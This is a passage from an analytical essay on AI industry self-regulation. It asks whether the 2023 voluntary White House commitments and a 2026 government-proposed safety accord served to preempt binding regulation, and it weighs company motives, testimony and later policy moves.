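The industry's joint promises look more like preemption than anything Anthropic has done alone. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary commitments at President Biden's White House to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, protect them from theft, and help people recognise AI-generated content. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and Gomez's Cohere, joined in September. There were no penalties for breaking the promises.

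Judging by the experiments of Malhotra and colleagues, voluntary programmes most reduce the demand for regulation when participation is broad, requirements are modest and the government is under pressure to act. But the companies that made the 2023 commitments said they would keep to them until regulations on the same issues came into force, and did not claim that the commitments made a law unnecessary. Amodei also testified to the Senate in favour of regulation in the same month, so a company could evidently sign the commitments without wanting to prevent a law.

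It is not clear that they prevented one, either. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Congress passed no comprehensive law in those years, but it might not have passed one anyway.

The accord of 2026 fits the preemption model better. It followed the most alarming series of AI safety failures so far, when citizens would have found it easiest to organise. Basu describes it as making self-regulation Washington's official response, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, likewise describes the terms as voluntary. The signatories ranged from Anthropic to Nvidia, which sells chips to the whole industry and would lose sales in a slowdown. They could agree on audits and board oversight but not on any limit to the pace of development.

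In the bargaining models, a weak threat of legislation produces a weak agreement. The threat from the White House in September 2026 was weak but not absent. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering whether to give the pact legal force. Sacks treated the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, as someone hoping to avoid a law would, while Amodei treated it as a first step towards legislation.

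The government proposed the accord, so signing it reveals less about a company's motive than adopting a restraint on its own initiative would. Refusing a president's invitation could have hurt a company, especially Anthropic, which the administration already distrusted. The signatories' next steps are more informative. A company is using the accord to preempt regulation if it cites the accord to oppose a bill, but not if it asks Congress to make the same audits compulsory. If preemption was the aim, it had not succeeded by the end of November, when Lotz found that calls for new restrictions were still growing.
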